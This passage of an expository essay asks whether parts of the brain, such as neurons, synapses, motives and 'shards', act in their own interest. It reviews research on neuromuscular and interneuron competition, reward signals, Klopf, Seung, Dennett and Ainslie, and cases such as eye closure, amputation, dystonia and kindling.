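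A fuller report, *Differential loss of neuromuscular connections according to activity level and spinal position* (1989), gives the size of the effect. Silenced neurons produced over 50% more force than neurons in normal animals. The difference lasted after the block wore off and each fibre was down to one axon, so silence had not merely delayed the losses. The losses also depended on a neuron's position in the spinal cord. Neurons at either end of the relevant stretch began with about as many fibres as those in the middle but ended up with 18 to 27% fewer, judging by force.

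These findings may be compatible, because the experiments changed different things. Buffelli and colleagues impaired a neuron's ability to excite the muscle but not its ability to fire, whereas Callaway and colleagues stopped the neuron from firing. Perhaps firing uses up resources that a neuron needs to maintain its endings, so a silent neuron can support more of them. An ending that works badly may still be at a disadvantage next to one that works well. The species, muscles and measurements also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

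An advantage for less active neurons could benefit the animal. In an adult muscle, neurons that control few fibres fire first, which allows gentle movements, and those that control many join in only when the animal needs more force. The 1989 report suggests that competition may help produce this arrangement by leaving the least active neurons with the most fibres. If the busiest neurons always won, they would end up with the most fibres and the animal would have less fine control.

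Competition may also improve the wiring in another way. In a few sheet-like muscles, fibres in different positions do different jobs, and Callaway cites evidence that losing connections improves the match between a neuron's position in the spinal cord and the position of its fibres in the muscle. In both cases the animal benefits from the overall pattern of connections, and no single axon has to be the most useful one for its fibre.

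### Which interneurons die

The same questions apply to the death of whole neurons. In the cortex, this has been studied most in interneurons, which are mostly inhibitory and connect with nearby cells. In mice, their number peaks five to seven days after birth and falls by around 30% over the next 10 to 12 days, according to *Development, Diversity, and Death of MGE-Derived Cortical Interneurons*.

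In *Intrinsically determined cell death of developing cortical interneurons* (2012), Derek Southwell, Arturo Alvarez-Buylla and colleagues transplanted immature interneurons from mouse embryos into the cortex of other mice. The transplanted cells died at about the same age as they would have in their original brains. Roughly the same fraction died each time, even though the number of cells transplanted varied 200-fold.

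Competition among the cells for a fixed supply of some survival chemical should have produced a different result. If the supply could support 1,000 extra cells, all of a transplant of 1,000 should survive, but 99.5% of a transplant of 200,000 should die. Southwell and colleagues concluded that death either is built into each cell or depends on signals that interneurons send one another.

Fong Kuan Wong, Oscar Marín and colleagues found in *Pyramidal cell regulation of interneuron survival sculpts cortical networks* (2018) that interneuron survival also depends on the activity of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. More interneurons survived when the team made pyramidal cells more active, and more died when it silenced them. Interneurons that received more excitation were also more likely to live. According to the review *Activity-dependent regulation of cortical cell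 numbers*, active pyramidal cells may keep interneurons alive by lowering their level of PTEN, a protein that blocks a chemical pathway needed for survival.

The number of pyramidal cells has a similar effect. *Serotonergic regulation of bipolar cell survival in the developing cerebral cortex* reports that more interneurons of three further types survived in mice with a mutation that prevented programmed death in pyramidal cells. The effect extends to the striatum, a region beneath the cortex, where the same mutation increased one type of interneuron by about 20% but left another unchanged (*Input-specific control of interneuron numbers in nascent striatal networks*). Wu, Dai and colleagues (2024) found that different types of pyramidal cell affect different types of interneuron (*Pyramidal neurons proportionately alter the identity and survival of specific cortical interneuron subtypes*).

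The two sets of results are consistent if the timing of interneuron death is largely built in but the proportion that dies can change. Southwell and colleagues varied the number of interneurons, while Wong and colleagues varied the activity around them. Each interneuron might need only a certain amount of excitation during a critical week or so, which it could get without taking any from its neighbours. Every interneuron that got enough would then survive, with no fixed limit on the number of survivors.

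That would be selection without competition. Cells would survive or die according to the excitation they receive, but one cell's survival would not cause another's death. Garson would not count this as selection, but Bourrat probably would. An experimenter could test for competition by silencing half of the interneurons in a patch of cortex. If the cells are competing, the other half should survive better than usual.

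### One reward signal or many teaching signals

Activity alone does not show whether a change in a synapse has helped the animal. In Edelman's theory, value systems supply this information by broadcasting the same signal to a large part of the brain. Such a signal can train a network, but the training may be very slow.

Suppose that on each attempt at a task, each of N neurons randomly fires a little more than usual (+1) or a little less (−1), and that the reward is the sum of these numbers. Every neuron should therefore learn to fire more, which it can do by multiplying its change by the reward and averaging the result over many attempts. Its own contribution to the average is 1. The other neurons add noise, which after T attempts has a typical size of √((N − 1)/T). This noise is larger than the neuron's own contribution until T reaches N − 1, which takes 10,000 attempts with 10,001 neurons.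 If each neuron received a separate signal about its own effect, a single attempt could be enough.

Real tasks may be easier than this. If neurons vary together in groups of 100, as they might in Edelman's theory, the same calculation gives about 100 attempts. Even so, a brain that could send different signals to different neurons would have a large advantage, and evidence suggests that some parts of the brain do this.

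The best-known case is the cerebellum. Each adult Purkinje cell has one particularly powerful input, a climbing fibre, which is the axon that remains after the others have withdrawn. According to theories from around 1970, this fibre carries a teaching signal. It often fires when a movement goes wrong, and other synapses on the cell that were active at about the same time tend to weaken. In rats, each neuron that sends out climbing fibres reaches only about seven Purkinje cells, so its signal is far more specific than dopamine released across a whole region.

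The hippocampus provides another example. In *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields* (2017), Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues described a long electrical event in a neuron's dendrites that can turn the neuron into a place cell almost at once. The event strengthens synapses that were active within a few seconds before or after it. The researchers could choose where on a track the neuron would fire from then on by artificially triggering these events while a mouse ran.

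The most direct evidence from the cortex is in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites*, which Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues first posted as a preprint in 2023. They connected a mouse's brain to a screen so that two sets of four or five neurons, mixed together in the same patch of cortex, controlled a striped pattern. Activity in one set turned the pattern towards the angle that earned a reward, and activity in the other turned it away. The researchers therefore knew how each neuron affected the result, which is almost never possible in an ordinary task.

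They recorded from the neurons' cell bodies and from their most distant dendrites. Signals in the dendrites carried information about reward and error, with opposite signs in the two sets of neurons. These signals also predicted whether a neuron would become more or less active with practice, and disrupting them impaired learning. A single broadcast signal would not by itself produce opposite effects in neighbouring neurons of the same type. This is good evidence for tailored signals, but it comes from a handful of neurons in an artificial task. It also does not show how the brain assigns each neuron its signal.

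For *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning* (2025), William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. On the dendrites near the cell body, a synapse tended to strengthen if it was active when the neuron fired. On the dendrites that reach towards the brain's surface, it tended to strengthen if nearby synapses were active at the same time. Blocking the neuron's firing reduced strengthening near the cell body but not on the upper dendrites. A single neuron therefore uses at least two rules, and one lets neighbouring synapses strengthen together whether or not the neuron fires. Either rule could operate with a broadcast reward or with tailored signals.

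Tailored signals count as instruction because they specify how each neuron should change. In Harnett's experiment, the signals pushed one set of neurons towards more activity and the other towards less, so the brain did not need to try out many variants and keep the best. A broadcast reward indicates only whether the latest attempt went well or badly, so the neurons have to vary by themselves before the reward can favour some of them over others. Instruction and selection can also work together. The event that creates a place cell selects among existing synapses by strengthening those that happened to be active, but it also instructs the neuron by determining where it will fire.

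The kind of signal affects how easily a useless part could gain strength. A group of neurons might always fire alongside a useful group but contribute nothing itself. A broadcast reward would strengthen both groups, because both are active whenever things go well, while a signal that reflected each neuron's own effect would strengthen only the useful group. Brains appear to use both kinds of signal, so such a useless group is more likely to survive where signals specific to each neuron are missing or inaccurate.

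## The view that neurons, synapses and motives act for themselves

Some theories describe the parts of a brain as if each had its own interests. A neuron might seek excitation, a synapse might seek reward, and a craving might compete with other motives for control of what a person does. Such a part threatens the animal only if its gains can diverge from the animal's, and the theories differ on whether they can.

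### Klopf's hedonistic neuron

A. Harry Klopf, a researcher at a US Air Force laboratory, thought that brains work much like societies. In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, Klopf (1972) pointed out that both are networks of one basic kind of element, and that both can recover lost functions after severe damage. He reasoned that if a neuron is like a person, and people seek pleasure, a neuron must seek pleasure too. He took a neuron's pleasure to be excitation and its pain to be inhibition.

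The analogy is a weak argument, and Klopf admitted that his reasoning was not rigorous, but it led him to a definite learning rule. A neuron's synapses change according to the input it receives in the second or so after it fires. Further excitation strengthens the excitatory synapses that made it fire, while inhibition strengthens the inhibitory synapses that were active when it fired. The neuron therefore comes to fire in situations where firing tends to bring excitation, much as a rat learns to press a lever that delivers food. Under Hebb's rule, by contrast, a synapse that helps a neuron fire grows stronger regardless of what follows.

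Klopf had to explain why neurons that seek excitation would keep an animal alive, when the animal needs food and safety. He proposed that regions concerned with emotion and bodily needs send excitation to a command centre deep in the brain when its decisions are good for the body, and inhibition when they are bad. Neurons in the command centre would then obtain excitation by looking after the body. Klopf saw keeping the body in a stable condition as only a means of obtaining excitation, and suggested that survival may matter less to living things than people assume.

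If excitation is no longer linked to bodily needs, what is good for a neuron may not be good for the animal. Suppose neurons A and B excite each other. Whenever A fires, B fires and excites A in return, so A's excitatory synapses grow stronger, and the same happens to B. The pair could go on exciting each other whether or not the animal benefits. Klopf used his theory to explain why epilepsy can get worse over time. In his account, the diseased patch keeps exciting healthy tissue nearby, which learns to become overactive as well.

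If Klopf's theory were true, such a loop would almost be a self-serving part, since it would gain strength at the animal's expense and keep firing because of that gain. But a seizure can also start because inhibition fails, without any neuron having learned to seek excitation. *Review of "The Hedonistic Neuron"* (1983) quotes the preface of Klopf's later book, where he wrote that neurons seek excitation within limits that normally prevent epilepsy. He also wrote that the book did not demonstrate the theory, and that doing so would require difficult experiments on neurons.

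Klopf's idea that the consequences of firing affect synapses has held up better than his choice of reward. In the striatum, some synapses strengthen only if dopamine arrives within seconds of both connected neurons firing. Dopamine reaches many neurons at once, so two neurons cannot supply it to each other just by firing back and forth.

### Seung's hedonistic synapse

The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung applied the idea of reward-seeking to synapses. A synapse often fails to release any chemical when a pulse arrives. In *Learning in Spiking Neural Networks by Reinforcement of Stochastic Synaptic Transmission* (2003), Seung proposed that this unreliability lets the brain try out variants, as mutation does in evolution. A "hedonistic" synapse becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward, whether it released its chemical or failed to. Punishment has the opposite effect.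 All the synapses receive the same reward signal.

Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-optimizing learning using stochastic release plasticity*, restate Seung's rule. Leaving out the short-lived trace that lets a synapse learn from a delayed reward, it is

p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−q</sup>)

Δq = η × (θ − p) × R

Here p is the probability of release, and q is an adjustable number that determines p, with q = 0 giving p = 0.5. The variable θ is 1 if the synapse released and 0 if it did not, R is the reward, and η sets the size of the step.

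Suppose two synapses, A and B, each release with probability 0.5. The reward is 1 if only A releases, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The four possible outcomes are equally likely.

| Outcome | Reward | Change in A's q | Change in B's q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A releases | 1 | +0.5η | −0.5η |
| Only B releases | −1 | +0.5η | −0.5η |
| Neither releases | 0 | 0 | 0 |

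On average, A's q rises by 0.25η and B's falls by 0.25η. If η is 0.4, one attempt raises A's probability of release to about 0.525 on average and lowers B's to about 0.475. The average reward is A's probability minus B's, so it rises from 0 to about 0.05.

B follows a reward-seeking rule, which makes it less active because its activity lowers the reward. B shares that reward with A and has no separate reward that releasing more could increase, so Seung's synapses are "hedonistic" without being selfish.

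Suppose B also receives a private reward of 2 whenever it releases. This raises the average change in B's q from −0.25η to +0.25η, so B grows more active even though it lowers the shared reward. The learning rule is the same in both cases, so whether it produces a self-serving synapse depends on where the reward comes from.

On average, the rule also gives no advantage to a synapse that doesn't affect the reward. Such a synapse releases as often before good results as before bad ones, so the changes cancel out over time. A useless group of neurons could gain from a shared reward if it always fired alongside a useful group. Seung's synapses avoid this problem because they vary independently.

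Xie and Seung (2004), in *Learning in neural networks by reinforcement of irregular spiking*, derived a similar rule for whole neurons. If a neuron fires more than expected and the reward is high, its excitatory inputs grow stronger and its inhibitory inputs weaken. They proved that, for a simplified neuron, these changes on average move the synapses in the direction that increases the expected reward. In a simulation, a network with ten neurons in its middle layer learned to respond when exactly one of its two inputs was active. It received a reward of 2 for each correct pulse and −1 for each incorrect one. When Xie and Seung reduced the reward for a correct pulse to 1, the network often got stuck on a poor solution. Parts that share a reward can therefore still fail to find a good solution, even though their interests are the same.

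### Larger networks

Seung discussed the objection that this kind of learning would never work in very large networks. Sun and colleagues tried to scale it up. Their rule is close to Seung's but adjusts the release probability directly, using the average of (θ − p) × R over many trials. They also replaced the raw rewards with ranks, so the best trial counts the most, but its weight doesn't depend on how far its reward exceeds the others.

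In training a simulated humanoid to move around, the method reached an average final score of 14,034, compared with 12,725 for a standard method that uses gradient descent, but it needed about eight times as much simulated experience. On handwritten digits, a small network trained with the method reached 96% accuracy, about one percentage point below an equivalent network trained by backpropagation, the usual way of calculating each weight's effect on the error.

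On a harder set of photographs, the new method reached 48%, and the article gives both 51% and 54% for backpropagation. Adding layers helped backpropagation but did little for the new method, which sometimes failed to learn at all. For the small networks that classified images, the team tested 20,000 random patterns of release before each change to the synapses. They acknowledge that this may be more than a brain could manage, although the method still worked, less accurately, with far fewer patterns.

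These results partly answer the objection. Synapses that share a single reward can learn more than toy problems, but they learn slowly, and less well in deep networks. Sun and colleagues think a brain would probably combine such a rule with others. This matters to the question of self-serving parts because the other rules might reward a part for something other than the success of the whole.

### Neurons with private rewards

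Ott (2020), in *Giving Up Control*, gave simulated neurons rewards of their own. Each neuron learned separately when to fire. All of them received a reward when the network kept a pole balanced on a moving cart. Each also received individual rewards for firing, for helping to keep the number of active neurons near a chosen level, and for correctly predicting which neurons would fire next.

The private rewards helped the network as a whole. With the task reward alone, a one-layer network took an average of 7,691 attempts to reach the target score, and no network with two or five layers reached it within the limit of 20,000. With all the rewards, the averages were 1,480, 1,910 and 4,824 attempts for one, two and five layers. A neuron's gain can therefore differ from the network's without harming the network.

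But Ott chose private rewards that were likely to encourage useful activity. The choice matters because, without a further rule, Ott expected the same group of neurons to fire all the time. They would earn rewards for being active, for firing in the right number and for correctly predicting which neurons would fire next, while the other neurons stayed silent. Ott therefore added a penalty for neurons that were always active or always silent.

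A group like that could be self-serving if it made the network worse at balancing the pole, but Ott does not report a test without the penalty. Ott interprets the results as evidence that competition among neurons is useful, but they could also mean that the private rewards kept the deeper layers active enough to learn. Removing the rewards one at a time would help separate these explanations.

### Dennett's feral neurons

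The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that real neurons have private interests too. In the 1970s he had explained the mind as a committee of simpler and simpler parts, ending with parts so simple that a machine could replace them. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, still accepted most of this but no longer thought the parts resembled computer components. A computer supplies all its circuits with power, whereas Dennett thought neurons had to compete for energy and raw materials. They also compete for chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, which in his metaphor they use to "buy" influence in their networks.

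In a later interview, which Melting Asphalt's *Neurons Gone Wild* quotes, Dennett called neurons "a little bit feral". All human cells descend from single-celled organisms that survived on their own for about a billion years. Most cells in the body have become "domesticated", but Dennett speculated that some genetic switch lets neurons recover part of their ancestors' independence, as pigs do when they escape from a farm.

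Dennett thought this would explain why the brain reorganises itself so readily. After Merzenich sewed two of a monkey's fingers together, the area of cortex devoted to them shrank, then returned to roughly its old size when he separated them. In people who wear a blindfold for long enough, the visual cortex begins to respond to touch. Dennett argued that idle neurons take on new work because a neuron without work stops receiving neuromodulators, loses its receptors for them and may eventually die.

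Some evidence fits this picture, such as Wong and colleagues' finding that excitation helps young interneurons to survive. But those interneurons may not be competing, and the reorganisation has simpler explanations. Existing connections may have grown stronger, as Makin and Krakauer argue. A neuron that fires too little might also strengthen all its synapses just to keep its firing rate steady. It would then respond to inputs that were previously too weak to affect it, and so appear to be looking for work.

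Similarly, some computer programs store data in branching structures that rebalance themselves when one branch grows too long. These programs only apply a few local rules, though the branches seem to aim for equal length. Dennett could reply that the same is true of a bacterium swimming towards food, which changes direction at random, but less often when the concentration of food is rising. Saying that it "seeks" food still helps predict where it will go.

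The idea that neurons are self-interested would predict something the local rules do not if a neuron could either get more neuromodulators or do something useful for the animal, but not both. A selfish neuron should choose the neuromodulators. Dennett's examples do not test this, because in all of them the neurons' new work is either useful or harmless.

Evolution also gives a reason to doubt that neurons would act selfishly. The neurons in an animal have almost the same genes, which reach the next generation only if the animal reproduces. A gene that made neurons more competitive would usually spread only if the competition helped the animal. A neuron could still become selfish through learning.

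Dennett described neurons as "good team players", unlike cancer cells, and did not claim that they harm the brain. On his account, a neuron does well by joining a network that influences behaviour, which usually helps the animal too. But a neuron can also do well without helping the animal, because a network that produces a pointless habit keeps its neurons as busy as one that helps the animal find food.

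*Neurons Gone Wild* goes further than Dennett. It argues that because neurons are selfish, larger parts of the brain are selfish too, including cravings and the self. This does not follow, since Xie and Seung's simulated neurons all sought reward but formed a circuit that only detected whether exactly one input was active. A larger part can differ from its neurons in whether it has a goal, so the case for selfish motives has to rest on how motives behave.

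### Ainslie's competing interests

The psychiatrist George Ainslie made that case by studying how people and animals choose between rewards at different times. Someone may sincerely plan to go to bed early and then stay up late, regret it, and do the same the next night. Ainslie explained this by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first short delay and more gradually after that. A simple version of the formula is

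value = amount/(1 + delay in days)

Suppose that a person can have either 50 units of some reward or 100 units three days later.

| Days until the smaller reward | Value of 50 | Value of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 |

Ten days ahead, the person prefers to wait for the larger reward, but the preference reverses when the smaller reward is less than two days away. This would not happen if every day of delay reduced value by the same percentage. If each day took off 20%, 100 units would be worth slightly more than 50 units three days earlier, however far away both were.

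Ainslie called the competing tendencies "interests". An interest consists of the behaviors that lead to a particular reward, and it survives because it sometimes obtains that reward. An interest in smoking now and an interest in staying healthy can both persist in the same person because each wins at different times. They can also act against each other. A smoker thinking about next year may throw the cigarettes away, then decide when the craving returns that today is an exception.

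Even pigeons can do something like committing themselves in advance. In an early experiment, Ainslie let pigeons peck a key for a small amount of food immediately, or leave it alone and receive more food a few seconds later. They nearly always pecked it, but a few learned to peck a different key beforehand, which prevented the tempting one from becoming available.

People can also resist temptation by treating one choice as a precedent for many. If the person in the example faces the same choice every day, taking 50 units today is worth more than waiting for 100. But if today's choice settles 15 daily choices, starting with today's, the smaller rewards have a total value of 165.9 and the larger ones 166.2, so waiting becomes slightly more attractive. Ainslie thought willpower largely consists of grouping choices in this way. It works only while people expect to keep their own rule, so a single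 lapse can do a lot of damage.

Of all these theories, Ainslie's comes closest to describing a self-serving part. In it, a part can clearly gain while the whole loses. When the short-term interest wins, it gets 50 units and the person gives up 100. That reward also makes it more likely to win again. If its excuses change whenever the person makes a new rule, it also pursues a goal.

However, the changing preferences do not show that the brain contains separate interests. The formula above describes a single process that values rewards at different times, which is enough to produce the reversal. Ainslie defined interests by the rewards they obtain, not by the neurons that produce them. To find out whether these interests are parts of the brain, a researcher would need to identify circuits that promote different rewards and show that each circuit grows stronger when the reward it promotes is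 chosen.

Separate motives might also be good for an animal. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model of an artificial agent with an independent "sub-agent" for each bodily need. Each sub-agent learns to satisfy its own need, and they compete over what the agent does next. The model's creators found that having several sub-agents helped the agent explore and adapt to a changing world. A hunger sub-agent gains only when the agent eats, but the agent needs to eat to survive, so the whole can benefit from parts with narrower aims than its own.

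### Shard theory

In 2022, the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that all human values consist of parts like these, which they call "shards". *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, describes a shard as an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. Shards form when something rewarding happens and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it. If a person tells a joke and finds a friend's smile rewarding, the thoughts behind the joke become more likely in similar situations. After many such events, the person has a lasting tendency to seek out friends and make them happy.

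Several shards may be active at once, and they compete over what the person does. A child who has often enjoyed juice develops a shard that "bids" for plans leading to juice when juice seems available, while other shards may bid against those plans. Something similar may happen in the lamprey, an eel-like fish. Different regions of its forebrain promote different actions, such as fleeing or clinging to a rock, and the striatum appears to hold all the actions back and then release the one with the strongest bid. In the lamprey, though, the strength of a bid is supposed to reflect how useful the action is to the animal at that moment.

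Pope and Turner think that values have to be learned because genes cannot specify them directly. Genes can build a detector for sugar on the tongue, but they cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent friendship. This is compatible with evidence that attitudes, including political ones, are partly heritable, because genes can influence how a brain learns without containing what it learns. Mathematical ability, for example, is partly heritable even though no gene encodes long division.

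In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) objects that the theory concentrates on learning from rewards in particular situations and neglects influences from higher levels of thought. For example, someone may give up a favourite food after reading how it is made, without having had a bad experience of eating it. The theory also does not specify how many neurons make up a shard, or whether a neuron can move from one shard to another, so it is difficult to test with brain recordings.

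In Ainslie's theory an interest competes for reward, whereas a shard pursues what past rewards have trained it to pursue. The juice shard steers the child towards juice even if the child is no longer thirsty and would enjoy something else more. A shard can therefore pursue something that isn't best for the person, although it should gradually weaken if it stops leading to rewards.

Pope has suggested that shards also act to preserve themselves. When a participant in an online discussion described human values as a bargain among many self-preserving parts, Pope agreed that this was roughly right. He added that the brain uses a different combination of neurons for each situation, so these parts are not fixed sets of neurons. He compared the parts to regions in a range of possible circuits, each "trying" to keep the brain using circuits from that region.

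Values could preserve themselves in a simple way. A person who values friendship spends time with friends, enjoys it, and comes to value friendship more. This does no harm. Values may also lead people to avoid experiences that would change those values. A father might refuse an addictive drug because he expects it would make him neglect his daughter. His love for her would then survive partly because it led him to refuse.

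That is still not evidence that the value aims to preserve itself, since the father may only want to protect his daughter. The two explanations predict different choices if he is offered a pill that would make him love her less but improve her life. We should expect him to take it if his love is directed only at her welfare, and to refuse it if his love is directed at its own survival. Even a refusal would be ambiguous, because he might also value their relationship.

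Self-preservation could also arise by selection. If values vary in how strongly they steer people away from experiences that would weaken those values, the ones that do so most should last longest. Some of these might be harmful, such as a suspicion of strangers that keeps a person from ever meeting a kind one. This suspicion would be self-serving in the full sense if it had grown strong because it prevented such meetings. To test this, researchers could track people's values over several years and record which experiences they avoid. They would also need to change some people's opportunities to avoid those experiences, since people with strong values may avoid more of them simply because they care more.

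## Whether a self-serving part has ever been found in a brain

A suspicion that lasts because it keeps a person away from kind strangers is a thought experiment, but researchers have documented several real cases in which part of a brain expands or persists while the animal suffers. The best known involve vision, touch, epilepsy and drugs. Harm is fairly easy to show in most of them, but it is much harder to show that a part behaves harmfully because doing so has helped it persist.

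### One eye taking over from the other

Garson's evidence that synapses compete came from Hubel and Wiesel's kittens, which grew up with one eye covered. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* reports that in the early recordings, just 1 of 84 cells in the visual cortex responded to the covered eye. Later studies traced the axons and found that the covered eye's share of the cortex had shrunk to 22–25%.

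*The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (Wiesel, 1981) describes the same effect in monkeys. Axons carrying signals from the two eyes normally end in alternating bands, each about half a millimetre wide. Hubel and Wiesel closed one monkey's right eye when it was two weeks old and left it closed for 18 months. The left eye's bands widened until some of them merged, while the right eye's bands shrank to thin strips. After such a closure, the eye itself still works, but the animal cannot see with it.

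Even a short closure can do lasting damage. Another monkey had one eye closed for nine days in its first month, then both eyes open for four years. Most of its cortical cells still did not respond to the eye that had been closed, and that eye's vision was at best half as sharp as the other's. Monkeys stay sensitive to eye closure, though less and less so, until they are more than a year old, so the wiring could still change after the eye reopened. The other eye's connections seem to have kept their cortical territory, probably through their own activity. If so, they pass the test for a self-perpetuating part.

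The takeover harms the animal only if the closed eye could see again. If the eye is lost for good, the animal loses nothing more when the other eye's connections use the spare cortex. Children born with a cataract can be harmed, because surgery that comes too late can clear the eye but leave them with poor sight. Makin and Krakauer say there is no clear evidence that the open eye sees better with the extra cortex. If they are right, the takeover may benefit only the connections themselves.

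Another of Wiesel's experiments suggests that the open eye's connections only look self-serving. He and his colleagues closed a monkey's right eye for its first three weeks, then opened it and closed the left eye instead. About eight months later, nearly all the cells responded only to the right eye. The same switch worked at six weeks but had no effect at one year. Whether the right eye's axons lost or won therefore depended on which eyelid was shut, not on whether they were a variety of axon unusually good at displacing its neighbours. To find selection for that ability, an experimenter would have to compare axons from the same eye and check whether those that displaced more rivals kept more branches.

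Makin and Krakauer doubt that "takeover" is the right word. Most cells in this part of the cortex already receive signals from both eyes, so closing one eye may only strengthen existing connections. When researchers followed individual cells in mice, the cells shifted towards the open eye during the closure and returned to their old preference afterwards. This explains well why closures at about one year of age changed the cells' preferences in Wiesel's monkeys but not the bands. It does not fully explain closures in the first weeks of life, because even the nine-day closure left one eye's bands narrower and the other's wider, so the axons themselves had changed how much space they occupied.

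### Dreaming as a defence

If parts of the cortex can lose territory when their input stops, the visual cortex should be at risk every night. *The Defensive Activation Theory* (Eagleman and Vaughn, 2021) proposes that dreaming protects it. The paper cites experiments in which touch began to activate blindfolded people's visual cortex within 40 to 60 minutes. Most vivid dreams happen in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when neurons in the brainstem send waves of activity through the relay nucleus for vision to the visual cortex. According to the theory, this activity keeps hearing and touch from taking over the visual cortex overnight.

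Eagleman and Vaughn predicted that animals with more adaptable brains would need more REM sleep. They compared 25 species of primate, from vervet monkeys, which spend 6% of their sleep in REM, to humans, who spend 21%. They estimated adaptability from the ages at which the young start to move around, stop nursing and reach adolescence. Each of these ages accounted for 17% to 32% of the variation in REM sleep, whereas body size and lifespan were not significantly related to it.

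This is weak support, because an animal that grows up slowly does not necessarily have a more adaptable visual cortex. Related species also tend to share many traits, and both REM sleep and slow development increase with closeness to humans, so the 25 species provide fewer independent comparisons than it seems. And if Makin and Krakauer are right that other senses only strengthen connections they already have, dreams may have less to defend against.

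Even if the theory is true, the visual cortex would keep its territory because of waves that start in the brainstem, not because it defends itself. The brainstem gains no cortex by sending the waves. The circuit would have evolved because animals that could see well on waking left more offspring, so the defence would serve the animal.

A self-serving visual cortex would keep its territory even when giving it up would benefit the animal. People born blind provide a natural test. They have the same brainstem waves, yet touch and hearing activate their visual cortex, and they dream of sounds and textures instead of images. The waves evidently do not reserve the cortex for vision in people who cannot see.

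### The map of a missing hand

Amputation should give neighbouring parts of the cortex their best opportunity to expand. In the cortex's map of the body's surface, the face lies next to the hand. After monkeys lose all feeling from an arm, the hand area begins to respond to touches on the lower face. But *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* reports that this response is much weaker than the face area's own, and that existing connections contribute substantially to such changes. In people, *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination* reports that brushing the face produced sensations in the missing hand in 42.1% of arm amputees.

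Most human studies compared amputees with other people, so they could not show how an amputee's own map had changed. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, avoided this problem by scanning three adults before they lost an arm and again afterwards, in one case for five years. During the scans, the participants moved their fingers and pursed their lips. After the operation, they moved the fingers of the phantom hand, which they could still feel. The muscles in what remained of the arm contracted, which showed that the participants were really trying to move.

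The brain's maps of the hand and lips barely changed after amputation. Researchers trained a computer program on brain scans taken before the amputation to tell which finger a person was moving, then tested it on movements of the phantom fingers. It was right 90% of the time for one participant after a year and a half, 89% for another after six months, and 67% for the third after five years. The third participant had already had trouble controlling the hand before losing it. The lip area did not expand into the hand area in any of the three. A separate group of 26 people, who had lost an arm 23.5 years earlier on average, had similar maps.

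Schone and colleagues also explain why earlier studies seemed to find a takeover. Those studies stimulated the remaining parts of the body and assigned each spot in the cortex to whichever part produced the strongest response there. A missing hand can't be stimulated, so this method assigns the hand area to the face even if the area responds only faintly to it. Schone and colleagues studied only three people, and some research has found larger changes in children. But for adults their study is better evidence than comparisons between different people, and it found no expansion that would suggest a self-serving part.

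The hand area could also be called self-serving, since it kept its territory for five years without a hand. If the area's own activity maintained its map of the hand, it would be self-perpetuating. Schone and colleagues think it more likely that signals from other parts of the brain, such as commands to move, keep the map in place. It is also unclear whether a person would benefit from having more cortex devoted to their lips.

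### Fingers that stop moving separately

Some musicians gradually lose the ability to move their fingers independently, a condition called focal hand dystonia. A pianist who has it may be unable to strike a key with the fourth finger without also bending the fifth. It affects about 1–2% of pianists, according to *Flexibility of movement organization in piano performance*, and can end a career.

The usual explanation is that practice has merged the fingers' maps. If two fingers move at nearly the same moment many thousands of times, the neurons for both fire together, the connections between them strengthen, and the two groups gradually become one. *The functional significance of cortical reorganization* describes brain scans in which the areas for different fingers lie closer together in musicians with dystonia than in people who do not play. *Sensory Abnormalities in Focal Hand Dystonia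 and Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* describes an experiment in which Byl and colleagues trained monkeys to repeat a hand movement intensively for 12 to 25 weeks. The monkeys' hand maps became distorted, and they developed symptoms like those of dystonia.

A merged group could perpetuate itself, because it moves both fingers at once and so produces more of the simultaneous signals that merged it. It also does obvious harm, but neither finger's group has benefited. Neither has expanded at the other's expense, and both have lost their function.

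Practice may not be the main cause of dystonia. *Proprioceptive Dysfunction in Focal Dystonia* reports that the finger maps are also abnormal for the unaffected hand, where the difference is if anything clearer. That suggests some people's brains are vulnerable from the start, which would also help explain why most pianists practise for years without trouble. One likely weakness is in surround inhibition, which normally suppresses neighbouring muscles when a person moves one finger. On this account, dystonia is mainly a failure of control, like the phantom hum that an injury might cause, and competition among neuronal groups isn't needed to explain it.

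### Seizures that become easier to start

In 1967 Graham Goddard reported that briefly stimulating certain regions deep in the brains of healthy animals once a day gradually gave them seizures. At first the current had little effect, but after two or three weeks the same current caused a full convulsion. This process is called kindling. *An Optogenetic Kindling Model of Neocortical Epilepsy* reports that Goddard called it "analogous to learning". In *Does the Engram of Kindling Model the Engram of Normal Long Term Memory?*, Goddard and Douglas attributed it partly to stronger synapses.

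Kindling is the kind of process Klopf had in mind when he suggested that a diseased patch of brain teaches healthy tissue to become overactive. According to *Generality of the kindling phenomenon*, kindling one site strongly affects how easily others can be kindled. The change persisted through 12 weeks without stimulation, after which rats needed about 90% fewer stimulations to have a convulsion again than they had needed the first time.

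This persistence is evidence against a self-perpetuating part. *The Role of GABA and Its Receptors in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* notes that kindled animals usually have no spontaneous seizures. The strengthened circuit lasted for 12 weeks although nothing was setting it off, so it seems more like lasting damage than something that keeps itself going.

If the stimulation continues for up to a few months, however, seizures can begin to occur spontaneously. *Electrographic Features of Spontaneous Recurrent Seizures in a Mouse Model* describes such seizures in mice, often starting in two areas at once. Each seizure could strengthen the synapses that produce the next one. To test this, researchers could suppress the seizures in half of the mice for several weeks and check whether the circuit becomes less excitable in those mice.

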